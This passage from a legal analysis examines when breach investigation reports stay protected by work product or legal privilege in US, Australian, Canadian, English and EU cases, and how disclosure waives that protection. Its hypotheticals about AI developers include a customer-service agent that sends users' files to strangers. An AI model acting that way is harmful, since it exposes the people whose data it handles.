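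### Target and Experian

Capital One cited four cases in which courts had protected breach reports, but three of the rulings contained almost no reasoning. Anderson found nothing useful in the orders concerning the restaurant chain Arby's and the retailer Genesco, and little more in the one concerning Target. That leaves only Experian, so companies have less supporting case law than the number of rulings suggests.

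Target, a retail chain, is still the model that lawyers cite for a two-track investigation. After its data breach, one team investigated for the business, to find out what had happened and respond. A separate team informed the lawyers, who needed to advise the company and defend it in court. In 2015, a Minnesota judge reviewed the disputed documents privately and largely upheld Target's claim that the lawyers' track was protected. Target had disclosed the business investigation, the lawyers' investigation did not focus on repairs, and lawsuits were already pending.

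This arrangement fits the work product test well. If the engineers already have their own account of the break-in, the company can plausibly say that it would not have bought another without the lawsuits. The customers still get the business track's account of the breach, but not the analysis that the company's lawyers commissioned, which is close to what the rule exists to protect.

The credit reporting company Experian won in California in 2017 on different facts. Its outside lawyers hired Mandiant soon after the breach. Mandiant gave its report to those lawyers, who passed it to Experian's in-house lawyers, and the company's incident response team never received the full version. Judge Andrew Guilford reasoned that Experian would have given that team the whole report if it had been more relevant to repairs than to the lawsuit. He treated Mandiant's earlier work for Experian as separate.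 Stark notes that he also accepted that Experian had business reasons to investigate, but still held that the report qualified as work product.

Experian is harder than Target to reconcile with the test. The company needed to learn how the breach had happened whether or not anyone sued. Withholding the full report from the response team is evidence that the company meant it for the lawyers, but it does not show that the company would not have commissioned a report without the prospect of litigation. Trenga observed that the Experian court had not examined in detail how Mandiant's work before the breach differed from its work afterwards. The Experian ruling also gives companies a reason to withhold a report from the people best placed to use it.

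### Clark Hill's second track

Capital One's main problem seemed to be its old contract with Mandiant. The law firm Clark Hill avoided that problem and still lost. Hackers attacked the firm in September 2017, and confidential information about a former client, Guo Wengui, became public. Guo sued and asked for all reports of the firm's investigation.

Clark Hill had a regular security vendor, eSentire. Its outside litigation lawyers hired a different company, Duff & Phelps, with an engagement letter stating that the "sole purpose" was to gather information for legal advice. Clark Hill described two tracks, in which eSentire investigated and repaired the damage to keep the business running while Duff & Phelps helped the lawyers. Clark Hill disclosed eSentire's documents and withheld Duff & Phelps's report.

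Boasberg (2021), in *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al*, found little support for this story. The attack began on September 12. At 1:30 p.m. on September 14, Clark Hill's head of information security asked Duff & Phelps for help, and its team arrived at 11:45 that night. The firm identified no investigative work by eSentire after that day, although the attack may still have been under way, and eSentire never produced anything comparable to the Duff & Phelps report. Boasberg concluded that the firm had used Duff & Phelps instead of eSentire, its usual vendor.

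Clark Hill's answers to Guo's written questions did much to undermine its claim that the report was protected. The firm had refused to explain its understanding of the attack, saying that this understanding came "solely" from outside lawyers and the consultants they had hired. If that was true, eSentire could not have told the firm how the attack happened, and there was no separate business investigation.

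The firm had also shared the report with members of its leadership and IT staff, and with the FBI. Its general counsel said the firm had used the report to manage "any issues", including potential litigation. Boasberg read the report and found pages of specific advice on tightening security. He held that it was not work product, because a similar document would probably have existed without any lawsuit. He also rejected attorney-client privilege, finding that Clark Hill's real aim was to get the consultants' expertise in cybersecurity.

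Boasberg did not reject two-track investigations in principle. He distinguished *Target* because the company in that case had conducted a real business investigation, had apparently shared the lawyers' report less widely for other purposes, and had not focused that report on repairs. He said, though, that he was only assuming *Target* was correctly decided.

### Rutter's and the uncertain breach

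Rutter's, a convenience store chain, received two security alerts on May 29, 2019. It hired the law firm BakerHostetler that day to advise on whether it had to notify anyone, and the firm hired the assessor Kroll the next day. Lawyers recommend this order. But when customers sued, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania rejected the company's work product claim in *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021).

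The Pennsylvania court applied a stricter test than the Virginia court, requiring that the document's primary purpose be to help with "identifiable" or "impending" litigation. The company must also have actually and reasonably expected a lawsuit. Kroll's contract described its task as finding out whether intruders had compromised sensitive data and, if so, how much. The court reasoned that a company that did not yet know whether it had been breached could not have believed that customers would sue over a breach.

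This reasoning goes too far as a general rule. A company can see signs of intrusion, expect customers to sue if a breach is confirmed, and commission an investigation mainly to prepare for those lawsuits. Still, the rest of the evidence supported the result. The vice president of technology, who had signed the contract with Kroll, testified that he had not contemplated lawsuits during Kroll's work and knew of nobody at the company who had. The company testified that Kroll would have done the work and prepared its report whether or not anyone sued. Rutter's paid Kroll directly, and there was no evidence that the lawyers received the report before the company did. The contract also called for Kroll to work with the IT staff to find and fix weaknesses.

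The same executive later declared that the report would have taken a substantially different form without the threat of litigation or the legal duty to notify people. The court gave this no weight because work product protection depends on anticipated litigation, and the duty to notify is not litigation. When a company commissions an assessment to comply with a law, the need to comply does not make the findings work product. If a lawyer needs the findings to advise on compliance, that could support a claim to attorney-client privilege.

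The table compares the five cases. A dash marks a point that played no reported part in the outcome.

| Case | Who hired the assessor | Scope | Who paid | Readers | Second track | Work product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (2015) | The company's lawyers | Informing the lawyers, with little focus on repairs | – | No sign of wide non-legal use | Yes, and Target disclosed it | Largely yes |
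| Experian (2017) | Outside lawyers | Analysis of the breach for the lawyers | – | Outside and in-house lawyers, but not the full report to the response team | Internal response team | Yes |
| Capital One (2020) | The bank and its lawyers, with a firm already on retainer | The services in the existing contract, plus penetration testing | The retainer and then the cybersecurity budget, later reclassified as legal | Lawyers, board, about fifty employees, four regulators, auditor | Internal inquiry with a short report | No |
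| Clark Hill (2021) | Outside lawyers, using a new firm | Cause and extent of the attack, with repair advice | – | Lawyers, leadership, IT staff, FBI | Claimed, but the judge did not accept it | No |
| Rutter's (2021) | Outside lawyers, though an executive signed the contract | Whether intruders had compromised data, and how much | The company directly | The company, with no evidence that lawyers received it first | – | No |

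### Why a useful report is hard to withhold

These cases do not support a simple checklist. Outside lawyers hired the assessor for Experian, Clark Hill and Rutter's, but only Experian won. A previous relationship with the assessor hurt Capital One but not Experian, and Clark Hill gained nothing from using a new firm. The source of payment seems to be minor evidence. It was consistent with the other evidence against Capital One and Rutter's, but neither court suggested that paying from the legal budget would have changed the result.

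The outcome usually depended on whether the company had another source for the information it needed as a business. Target had one, so its lawyers' report appeared to go beyond what the business needed. Because Clark Hill had no other source, the judge inferred that it would have bought the Duff & Phelps report even without the prospect of litigation. Capital One's contract already entitled the bank to a report on any breach, whether or not litigation was expected.

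A lawyer's involvement may still be important, though it is not sufficient. Judge Rakoff rejected Heppner's work product claim in 2026 partly because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents he made with a chatbot. A company needs a lawyer who actually asked for the report, and it must also show that it would not have obtained much the same report otherwise.

Under this test, using a report can make it harder to withhold. Engineers want specific repair recommendations, but these make the report look like a business document. The board and the auditor need to know what happened, but each new reader gives an opponent evidence that the report had other uses. Trenga's distinction softens this a little, because wide circulation does not prove that a report was made for business reasons. A company might write a report for its defence and only later discover that its engineers need it.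 It would then have to explain why each reader needed the report, which Capital One failed to do.

A genuine two-track investigation reduces the conflict, because the engineers can act on the business report while the lawyers keep theirs confidential. But the company has to run a second investigation and disclose the report from the first. A company that wants to hide the important findings will be tempted to leave them out of the business report and put them only in the lawyers' report. Capital One's internal report and Clark Hill's missing one show how a two-track investigation can fail. If the business report could not have met the company's needs, a judge is likely to conclude that the lawyers' report did.

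All this evidence comes from data breaches, and mostly from disputes serious enough to produce a written ruling. The cases would not include a company whose two-track investigation was so well designed that nobody challenged it. McGuireWoods (2021) nevertheless notes that only a handful of companies had succeeded in claiming work product protection for breach investigations, even though one might expect every company to anticipate lawsuits after a breach.

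An AI developer that has an outside evaluator test each new model before release would face the same difficulty as a company that commissions routine penetration tests. Its position would be better if someone had already threatened to sue over a specific harm, and its lawyers then asked an evaluator to investigate that harm separately from the engineers' own tests.

### When an opponent needs the report

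Even if a report qualifies as work product, an opponent can obtain it by showing substantial need and undue hardship, a stricter test than the one for ordinary documents. According to the notes printed in the U.S. Code (2011), the drafters removed the requirement to show good cause for requesting documents generally, but required a showing of need for trial preparation materials. Attorney-client privilege, which Boasberg called "absolute", has no such exception, so a company has good reason to claim both protections.

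Convenience is not enough to overcome work product protection. Anderson acknowledged that having Mandiant's results would be more efficient for the customers, but noted that they might be able to get the event logs and network diagrams Mandiant had studied. He did not need to decide the point, but his remark fits the view of Schwarcz and colleagues that opponents in breach cases will seldom succeed with this argument.

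However, the raw evidence does not always survive. Stark describes companies overwriting logs in the normal course of business, archives becoming corrupted and staff reusing hardware. Suppose an assessor copied a server's memory during an attack, and the company then wiped the server to get back to work. If the assessor's report contains the only surviving record of which files the intruder opened, a customer suing over those files has a strong case for seeing that part of the report.

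The rule gives extra protection to opinions and legal theories about the litigation, whether they come from a party's lawyers or its other representatives, so it may cover some of the assessor's own judgements. A court might therefore order the company to hand over a timeline of the intrusion and a list of the stolen files, but let it redact the assessor's view of whether the company's defences were adequate.

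AI evaluations could raise the same problem when a developer changes or withdraws the model. An opponent with access to the tested version could run similar prompts and record the answers, at some expense. If the developer has deleted that version, the evaluator's records may be the only evidence of how it behaved, and the opponent would have a much better argument than Capital One's customers did.

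## How other countries decide the same question

In England, Australia and the European Union, the corresponding protections are called legal professional privilege. In England and Australia, this consists of advice privilege, which covers communications made to obtain or give legal advice, and litigation privilege, which covers material made for an actual or expected lawsuit. These roughly match attorney-client privilege and work product protection, but an opponent cannot overcome litigation privilege just by showing a need for the document.

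### The dominant purpose test

Commonwealth courts ask which purpose mattered most when the company commissioned a document. The leading English case, *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), concerned an internal report on a collision that had killed a railway employee. The railway wanted the report both for preventing another accident and for defending itself against claims, and marked it in the heading as being for its solicitor. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ordered the railway to give the report to the employee's widow because the legal purpose did not outweigh the safety purpose.

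Australia's High Court adopted the same dominant purpose test in a 1999 tax case. *Medibank Private Limited v McClure* (Wigney, Lee and Hespe, 2026) defines the dominant purpose as the "ruling, prevailing or most influential purpose". A document may have other purposes, but the legal one must prevail.

A report commissioned 60 percent for engineers and 40 percent for lawyers would fail this test but would probably pass the D.C. Circuit's. A report split equally would also fail this test. The nearest American rule requires legal advice to be "the" primary purpose of a document.

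The Australian test also overlaps somewhat with the test that Capital One failed. In *Robertson v Singtel Optus Pty Ltd*, Justice Beach (2023) suggests asking whether the company would have created the document even if it had not wanted legal advice. If so, he says the document "may not" qualify for privilege. In Virginia this question is a separate requirement, whereas Beach treats it as a practical way of finding the dominant purpose.

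Australian law is more generous than American law about the assessor's role. Under *Kovel*, a company has to argue that the assessor works like an interpreter between client and lawyer. Australian courts look at what the assessor did for the client and why, so a report to the company's lawyer can be privileged even if the assessor was neither an agent nor an interpreter. Disputes over breach reports in Australia are therefore almost entirely about the report's purpose.

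### Optus and its media release

Between 17 and 20 September 2022, intruders took customer data from Optus, an Australian telephone company. Its general counsel, Nicholas Kusalic, learned of the attack on 21 September and thought it might affect up to 9.5 million people. He expected regulators to investigate and customers to sue, and the company hired the law firm Ashurst the next day.

On 3 October, Optus announced that the consulting firm Deloitte would carry out an "independent external review" of the attack and of the company's security systems, controls and processes. Optus said its chief executive, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, had recommended the review. She said it would help Optus prevent another attack and might help other organisations, and that she was committed to rebuilding customers' trust. Optus did not mention legal advice in the announcement.

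Deloitte had already started work when the board approved its appointment on 11 October, in a resolution that also gave no legal purpose. Ashurst formally engaged Deloitte on 21 October, but the engagement letter defined the purpose as an external review of the incident and of Optus's security. Deloitte added that if the client wanted privilege, it would have to tell Deloitte in writing what procedures to follow. Ashurst sent a privilege protocol four days later. On the same day, Optus mentioned the Deloitte review in an open letter to customers and promised to share lessons from the attack.

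When customers sued, Optus claimed privilege over the report and relied only on a sworn statement from Kusalic. Beach accepted that legal risk had been at the front of Kusalic's mind. But he found that Optus had also commissioned the report to find the causes of the attack so that management could fix them, and to review how the company managed cyber risk. He thought the chief executive's own words were the best evidence of why she wanted the review, and she had not testified.

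Optus asked the Full Federal Court for leave to appeal. Lawyers Weekly's *Optus denies claims of cloaking Deloitte cyber attack report findings* reports that Optus's barrister argued the media release was meant to "calm everybody down", not to record the purpose of the report, and that nobody would expect a company to announce it was rushing off to see its lawyers. This is a fair point about press releases in general, but it would have been more persuasive if someone who approved the release had testified that the report had a different purpose, or if the board's resolution had stated one.

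The Full Court refused Optus leave to appeal in May 2024. Optus had argued that the judge was bound to accept Kusalic's statement because the customers' lawyers had not cross-examined him. According to QLS Proctor's *Report created for multiple purposes* (2024), the judges replied that no rule of law requires a court to accept unchallenged evidence. Kusalic had not acknowledged the other purposes, so he could not explain why the legal one outweighed them. A summary by Maurice Blackburn, a law firm that brings class actions, quotes the court's conclusion that Kusalic had proved his own purpose but not the company's.

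iTnews' *Optus loses bid to hide Deloitte report on data breach* relays a newspaper report that Optus accepted the judgment. The ruling did not make the Deloitte report public, although iTnews expected parts of it to emerge as the case progressed.

### Medibank's four consultants

Medibank, a health insurer, discovered an intruder in its systems on 12 October 2022. A week later, the intruder demanded a ransom and showed that customer data had been stolen. Customers later sued and asked for documents from several consultants. In *McClure v Medibank Private Limited*, Justice Rofe (2025) examined the purpose of each document separately and reached different results for different documents.

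Rofe upheld privilege over three emails from the security firm CyberCX and their attachments. Medibank's outside lawyers, King & Wood Mallesons, had to advise the board by 29 October on whether paying the ransom would break laws against money laundering, terrorism financing or dealing with people under sanctions. To do that, they needed to know who the extortionists were. CyberCX's contract also covered public relations, but she held that a particular email can still have a dominant legal purpose when the contract has mixed purposes.

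The security firm CrowdStrike had started work on 12 October, under a contract stating that its services would support legal advice. Rofe did not accept this description, because Medibank had hired CrowdStrike within hours of discovering the attack and its urgent concern was to stop the intrusion. On 18 November the lawyers engaged CrowdStrike themselves, and four days later one of the lawyers asked for a report on which systems the intruder had entered and when. Rofe held that this report and a later one on a particular set of software were privileged, although nothing suggested that CrowdStrike's services had changed. The information CrowdStrike had collected earlier remained unprivileged.

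Unlike the judges in the Capital One case, Rofe considered the specific request for each report, not only the fact that the services were unchanged. The two cases' results are easier to reconcile than their reasoning, because Medibank's business had another account of the attack. Threat Intelligence, its regular incident-response firm, had written a report in December 2022, which Medibank gave to the privacy regulator and customers. Medibank's lawyers then hired Threat Intelligence for separate work, and Medibank successfully claimed privilege over the two resulting reports.

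Medibank lost its claim to privilege over the three Deloitte reports. One reviewed the incident, one analysed its root cause, and one assessed whether Medibank had complied with CPS 234, the information security standard of the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises insurers.

Medibank announced the review to the stock exchange on 7 November 2022, before choosing Deloitte. It said the review was meant "to ensure that we learn from this event" and to protect customers better, and promised to share the key outcomes "where appropriate". On 15 November, it sent draft terms of reference to APRA, which suggested that the review also cover the root cause, weak controls, breaches of CPS 234 and the company's response. Later that day, Medibank's lawyers issued an engagement letter stating that Deloitte's work was for the "dominant purpose" of helping them give legal advice.

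Medibank offered much stronger evidence than Optus had. Its chairman, chief executive and general counsel and a partner at its law firm gave sworn statements that the purpose was legal. The chairman added that the board would have relied on the internal investigation if it had needed to know what happened only for operational reasons. Rofe accepted that the chairman and chief executive believed what they said, but still found that the legal purpose did not outweigh the others. Allens' *Mixed results in Medibank class action on privilege claims over investigation reports* (2025) concludes that privilege claims can be difficult even with carefully prepared witness evidence.

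On 20 March 2026, the Full Federal Court refused Medibank leave to appeal. Justice Lee, who gave the main reasons, wrote that if the wording of an engagement letter decided the matter, privilege would become "a matter of drafting rather than substance". Medibank argued that it had sensibly tried to meet its legal and regulatory needs with one review instead of paying for several. Lee thought this helped the other side, because it suggested the report was "designed to do several important jobs at once".

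Lee disagreed with Rofe on one point that did not affect the result. She had held that, even if the incident review was privileged, Medibank had waived privilege in part of it by announcing that it was carrying out Deloitte's recommendations. Lee considered the announcement too general to waive privilege because it did not reveal the substance of the report. An Australian company can therefore say publicly that a review produced recommendations without necessarily waiving privilege. But if it announces when commissioning the review that the aim is to learn lessons, a court may accept that as the review's purpose.

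The parties argued over three documents for three days before Rofe and two days before the Full Court, where six barristers appeared. Lee suggested that courts should find a cheaper way to decide such questions.

### LifeLabs and the facts in a consultant's report

Canadian courts also apply a dominant purpose test to litigation privilege, but the LifeLabs case was mainly about whether privilege covers facts. In 2019, a cyberattack on LifeLabs, which runs medical laboratories, exposed the health information of millions of Canadians, and the company paid the attackers to return the data. The privacy commissioners of Ontario and British Columbia jointly investigated.

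According to Mondaq's *The LifeLabs data breach*, the Ontario and British Columbia commissioners asked LifeLabs for documents including a security firm's report on how the attack had happened, that firm's emails with the attackers, and an internal analysis of whose health information was affected. LifeLabs claimed privilege. The commissioners ordered the company to produce the reports, then read them to decide whether they were privileged. LifeLabs also claimed privilege in Saskatchewan, where, according to *Forensic reports are not privileged* (2024), it refused to give the provincial commissioner any incident reports by outside IT firms.

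The commissioners finished their own report in 2020. They found that LifeLabs had not taken reasonable steps to protect the information, and ordered improvements, which LifeLabs made. LifeLabs objected to publication because it said the report contained privileged information. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, the two offices found too little evidence that privilege covered the facts in their report.

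Ontario's Divisional Court upheld the commissioners' decision in 2024. According to the law firm BLG (2024), the court found that neither solicitor-client privilege nor litigation privilege covers underlying facts that the company would otherwise have to disclose. Health privacy law required LifeLabs to account for the breach to the commissioners, and having a consultant record the facts in a report for its lawyers did not remove that duty.

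Under *Upjohn*, a company's opponent in the United States usually has to get the facts from a source other than the privileged communications. In Ontario, the regulators could publish facts that LifeLabs said came from privileged documents. This difference matters most when the assessor discovered something that no employee knew. But the Ontario ruling depends on a legal duty to give the regulator the information, so it does not automatically help a customer who is suing.

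Krebs, Frelick and Ward (2024) noted in *Navigating legal privilege in cyber incident response* that LifeLabs was seeking leave to appeal. Ontario's Court of Appeal refused leave, and the commissioners published their report in November 2024 without the consultant's report. Klein points out in *Notes from the IAPP Canada* that the commissioners' report was more than four years old by then. LifeLabs's unsuccessful privilege claim had kept the findings from patients for all that time.

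### England: who is the client?

English law is generous to companies that expect a prosecution or a lawsuit, but much less so to those that only want advice.

The English Court of Appeal interpreted litigation privilege broadly in *SFO v ENRC*, a case about a mining company. After a whistleblower alleged corruption in late 2010, ENRC's lawyers interviewed witnesses, and forensic accountants reviewed its books. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud and bribery, later demanded the results. A High Court judge largely sided with the SFO in 2017, but the Court of Appeal reversed most of that decision in 2018 and held that the accountants' review was privileged. It found that ENRC had reasonably expected a prosecution when it began investigating, and that litigation privilege covers work done to avoid a prosecution as well as to fight one.

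The SFO argued that ENRC had also investigated for compliance and good governance. The Court of Appeal replied that companies maintain such standards partly because the criminal law punishes those that do not, so investigating the allegations was part of preparing a defence. The Australian judges were more willing to treat governance as a separate purpose. The English decision may not help a company much after a data breach, because ENRC was responding to a criminal allegation, whereas Optus and Medibank had also promised their customers better security.

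If a company does not expect litigation, it can rely only on advice privilege, which in England is narrow. In *Three Rivers (No 5)* (2003), creditors of the failed bank BCCI were suing the Bank of England, which had supervised it. The Bank had appointed three officials to deal with its solicitors during an earlier public inquiry. The Court of Appeal held that only this small unit was the client. Documents that other employees prepared were not privileged, even if the Bank intended them for the solicitors. The U.S. Supreme Court had rejected a similar limit in *Upjohn*. In *ENRC*, the Court of Appeal said it would have departed from *Three Rivers* if it could, because the rule puts large companies at a disadvantage, but that only the Supreme Court could change it.

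An outside assessor is in a weaker position than those employees. Since an 1881 case about surveyors' reports, English courts have refused to extend advice privilege to an outside expert's report to a solicitor, so *Kovel* has no real English equivalent. To be protected, the report needs litigation privilege, which requires adversarial proceedings, where two sides contest a claim or charge. A regulator's request for information may not qualify. Australian privilege, by contrast, can cover material prepared for a regulatory investigation.

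### The European Commission and in-house lawyers

EU rules on privilege apply when the European Commission investigates a company for breaking competition law. In February 2003, Commission officials searched the offices of an Akzo Nobel chemicals subsidiary near Manchester and copied two emails between the subsidiary's general manager and an in-house lawyer. The company argued that the lawyer was as independent as any outside lawyer because he belonged to the Dutch bar.

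In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a communication is privileged only if it relates to the client's rights of defence and involves an independent lawyer, meaning one the client does not employ. The lawyer must also be entitled to practise in the European Economic Area. The Court reasoned that an employed lawyer depends on the company economically and cannot easily ignore its commercial aims, whatever professional rules apply.

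A report that a general counsel commissions and receives would therefore be exposed in such an investigation, even if a court in Sydney or New York would protect it. Hiring an outside law firm may not be enough. At an earlier stage of the Akzo case, a lower EU court accepted that preparatory documents can be privileged, but only if the company made them "exclusively" to seek legal advice from an outside lawyer in exercising its rights of defence. This test is stricter than a dominant purpose test because any real business purpose defeats the claim.

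No EU court has decided how far these rules apply when the Commission uses its powers over AI developers under the AI Act. They arguably apply because the same institution would be investigating, and because the Court based privilege on general principles of EU law rather than on the wording of the competition rules. A developer could argue for broader protection by citing a 2024 tax case from Luxembourg, in which the Court held that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects legal advice from a lawyer in any area of law, not only advice for a defence. But that case concerned an outside law firm, so it does not clearly cover advice from in-house lawyers, and it does not settle whether a technical evaluator's report is protected.

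### One report in five legal systems

Suppose an AI developer operates in all these places and one of its models exposes customers' files. Its lawyers hire an evaluator to find out why, and the developer wants to withhold the report everywhere. Courts and regulators would each start from their own rules:

| Where someone asks for the report | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Federal court in Virginia | For work product protection, that a lawsuit was likely and that it would not otherwise have had much the same report |
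| Australia | That the legal purpose outweighed every other, judging by the conduct of the board and executives as well as the lawyers |
| Ontario | That the report meets the test for privilege, although the privacy commissioner can still obtain facts the developer has a legal duty to disclose |
| England | That it reasonably expected adversarial proceedings and commissioned the report mainly for them |
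| European Commission, if the competition rules apply | That the report was made only to obtain advice from an independent lawyer entitled to practise in the European Economic Area, in exercising its rights of defence |

To have a good chance of keeping the report privileged in all five jurisdictions, the developer would need to wait until a claim or charge was likely, then have an outside law firm with European lawyers commission the report for that dispute alone. The developer could not tell customers that the report was meant to learn lessons, or let a safety regulator help set the report's scope. The engineers would need a separate report for their repairs, which the developer would probably have to disclose. A routine evaluation before a model's release would probably not be privileged in any of the five jurisdictions.

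## How showing or relying on a report can end its protection

A company can lose a report's protection through waiver, usually by disclosing the report or relying on it in court. Waiver can occur even if the company did not intend it.

In the United States, attorney-client privilege is easier to lose than work product protection because the two serve different purposes. Attorney-client privilege lets clients speak to their lawyers in confidence, and a client who shows the conversation to an outsider gives up that confidence. Work product protection lets a party prepare its case without its opponent reading the preparations, so showing them to a friendly outsider does little harm. According to The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Application of Attorney-Client Privilege and Work-Product Protection* (2020), a guide from a legal research institute, a company generally waives attorney-client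 privilege by disclosing to any third party, but generally waives work product protection only by disclosing to an adversary or to someone likely to pass the material to one.

Circulating a report inside the company can also end its protection. In 2001, a New York federal court held that Time Warner had lost privilege in legal advice by passing it to a worker who did not need to know it. Engineers who have to repair a flaw need some of an assessor's findings, but a company may find it harder to justify sending them the lawyers' advice as well. The risk may be greater in Illinois and a few other states that still limit privilege to senior management under the "control group" test, which the Supreme Court rejected for federal law in *Upjohn*.

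### One report and four outside readers

Suppose an AI developer's customer-service agent sends some users' files to strangers. The users threaten to sue, and the developer's law firm hires an evaluator to find out what happened and help defend against the claims. Assume the evaluator's report qualifies for both protections, and that four outsiders then ask to see it.

The developer's auditor wants to know whether the company should set money aside for the lawsuits. Showing the auditor the report puts attorney-client privilege at risk, but work product protection will probably survive. The best recent authority is *In re FirstEnergy Corporation* (2025), from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio and three other states.

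The Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy and its board hired two law firms to investigate after federal prosecutors accused a state legislator of running a bribery scheme and implicated the company. Shareholders suing for fraud persuaded a trial judge to order the release of the investigation documents, but the appeals court set the order aside. The shareholders had argued that FirstEnergy waived both protections by giving thousands of documents to its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. The court disagreed because the auditor's own memoranda showed that FirstEnergy had held back privileged documents, and sharing unprivileged documents does not waive either protection.

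The court added that anything the auditor received would at least remain work product, because the auditor was not an adversary. Professional rules required it to keep client information confidential, and it would have to withdraw once litigation against its client was imminent. Withdrawal is not entirely reassuring, since the auditor would already have read the documents. The court also limited its finding to "this record". A New York trial judge had reached the opposite result in 2002, in *Medinol v. Boston Scientific*, reasoning that an auditor has to scrutinise its client independently. The developer's safest course is to give its auditor the underlying facts but not the report.

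Showing the report to the developer's insurer is riskier. Both companies want the users' claims to fail, and the Sedona Conference lists a common interest as an exception to waiver of attorney-client privilege. But the evaluator may have found that the developer had switched off a safeguard it had promised in its insurance application to maintain. The insurer could then refuse to pay, and the developer would have given its report to an opponent. In one Virginia case, a court found that an insurer began to anticipate litigation with its customer on the day it denied coverage. After such a denial, the developer could hardly argue that the insurer was not an adversary, but it is less clear whether the insurer counts as one before then.

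A bank that uses the same AI agent wants to read the report before renewing its contract. Showing it the report would probably waive the developer's attorney-client privilege, because courts generally excuse a disclosure only when the parties share a legal interest, and the bank's interest is commercial. A confidentiality agreement would not normally prevent that waiver, but it would help the developer keep work product protection by making the bank less likely to pass the report to the users' lawyers. However, if the leaked files belonged to the bank's own customers, the bank might also be preparing a claim against the developer, and showing it the report could then waive work product protection too.

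If the Federal Trade Commission opens an investigation and the developer volunteers the report in the hope of leniency, the developer risks losing both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection, because an agency that may bring a case is an adversary. A company that hands over a report only under compulsion has a better argument that it waived nothing, since the usual rule concerns voluntary disclosure. Some statutes also prevent waiver when a company shows privileged material to a particular regulator, such as a bank supervisor.

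### The argument for selective waiver

Companies have long asked courts for a more general exception. Under selective waiver, a company could show privileged material to a government agency and still withhold it from everyone else. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agencies can act sooner, and with better information, when companies volunteer the results of their own investigations.
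2. Fewer companies will volunteer them if private litigants can then demand the same documents.
3. Selective waiver costs those litigants nothing, because a company that kept its report from the agency would have kept it from them too.
4. Courts should therefore treat disclosure to an agency as a waiver only towards that agency.

In the late 1970s, the Eighth Circuit, which covers several Midwestern states, accepted selective waiver in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith*. Diversified had given the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a law firm's report on possible bribery. The court worried that a full waiver would discourage companies from hiring independent lawyers to investigate them.

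Most other federal appeals courts that have considered the idea have rejected it. Few people dispute the first premise. In a 1991 case about Westinghouse, the Third Circuit objected mainly that the conclusion does not follow. Attorney-client privilege exists to encourage frank conversations between clients and lawyers, and encouraging companies to cooperate with agencies is a different aim. If that aim deserves a new protection, a legislature can create one. The court reasoned similarly about work-product protection, which exists to keep a party's preparations from its adversaries, because Westinghouse had voluntarily shown its material to two adversaries, the SEC and the Justice Department.

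The second premise is also weak. A company that cooperates may avoid charges or pay a smaller penalty, which is often reason enough to volunteer a report even if private litigants may get it later. Companies have continued to cooperate where courts reject selective waiver.

The third premise depends on the second. If the company would have withheld its report without selective waiver, private litigants lose nothing from it. But if the company would have cooperated anyway, selective waiver denies them a report they could otherwise have obtained. The dispute is therefore mostly about how companies behave, and judges have had little evidence of that beyond the cases before them.

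A confidentiality agreement with the agency may not help. The hospital company Columbia/HCA had one when it gave documents to federal investigators, but in 2002 the Sixth Circuit found that it had waived both protections completely. The Sedona Conference notes that some courts have enforced such agreements, so the outcome can depend on where the later lawsuit takes place. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected selective waiver in 2012. A California AI developer that voluntarily gives a privileged evaluation to a federal agency would therefore have little basis for withholding it from users who sue in federal court.

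### How much a waiver covers

When a company has waived protection for one document, its opponents usually ask for everything related to it. Courts used to grant such requests fairly often for attorney-client privilege but seldom for work product. Federal Rule of Evidence 502, in force since 2008, now applies one test to both. If a company waives protection by disclosing material in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency, the waiver extends to undisclosed material only when all of these conditions hold:

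1. The company waived the protection intentionally.
2. The disclosed and undisclosed material concern the same subject.
3. Fairness requires considering them together.

Suppose the developer gives the FTC a chapter in which the evaluator reports that the agent leaked files in 2 of 1,000 English conversations, but withholds an appendix recording leaks in 300 of 1,000 Spanish conversations. The chapter is misleading without the appendix, so a judge would have good reason to order the release of both. The same evaluator's report on an unrelated product would probably stay protected.

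Rule 502 limits how far a waiver extends but does not restore protection for the chapter the developer chose to disclose. Its drafters considered selective waiver and left it out. The rule's test also does not govern disclosures outside federal proceedings to a business partner or a newspaper. Courts rely on earlier case law for those.

Under other parts of the rule, a company that accidentally discloses protected material in a federal case keeps its protection if it took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and promptly tried to correct it. A federal judge can also order that a disclosure connected with a pending case does not waive protection, and that order binds other federal and state courts. A private agreement binds only the parties who made it, unless the judge includes it in an order. A developer already in litigation can therefore ask for protection before it hands over a report,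 but one facing only an agency's inquiry usually has no judge to ask.

### Acting on the findings and announcing them

FirstEnergy used its lawyers' findings to make employment and business decisions, and the trial judge treated this as a reason to order disclosure. The Sixth Circuit held that privilege depends on whether a company seeks legal advice, not on what it later does with that advice.

This is more generous than the Capital One decision, in which Judge Trenga treated how a report was later used as evidence of why the bank wanted it. But FirstEnergy's lawyers were investigating possible crimes after prosecutors had implicated the company and subpoenaed it. They worked out what had happened, whether it was lawful and what liability could follow. An assessor's report on how an intruder got past a firewall is much further from legal advice. A company that acts on such a report could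 cite *FirstEnergy*, but it would first have to show that it commissioned the report for legal advice or litigation.

FirstEnergy had also disclosed some results of the investigations in civil litigation and in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend charges while a company meets agreed conditions. The court found that most of this information had never been privileged and that the rest tended to be bare conclusions. A company can state its lawyers' final findings without waiving either protection, as long as it does not reveal the substance of their advice. When Medibank sought leave to appeal in Australia in 2026, Justice Lee took a similar view of its announcement and disagreed with Justice Rofe's 2025 ruling on that point.

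This distinction gives a company an awkward incentive to reassure the public about an external assessment with the kind of statement that readers are least able to check. "Our evaluator found no serious risk" looks like a bare conclusion. A statement that the evaluator ran 400 tests, and that the model gave dangerous help in three of them, reveals some of the report's content and may put more of its protection at risk.

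Appeals courts seldom rule on these questions because a company usually cannot appeal a discovery order until its case ends, after its opponents have read the documents. FirstEnergy had to ask for mandamus, an exceptional order that corrects a lower court's clear and serious error. The Sixth Circuit noted that releasing the documents in one case would probably force the company to release them in others. Ohio's consumer advocate had already demanded them in a separate proceeding because of the trial judge's order.

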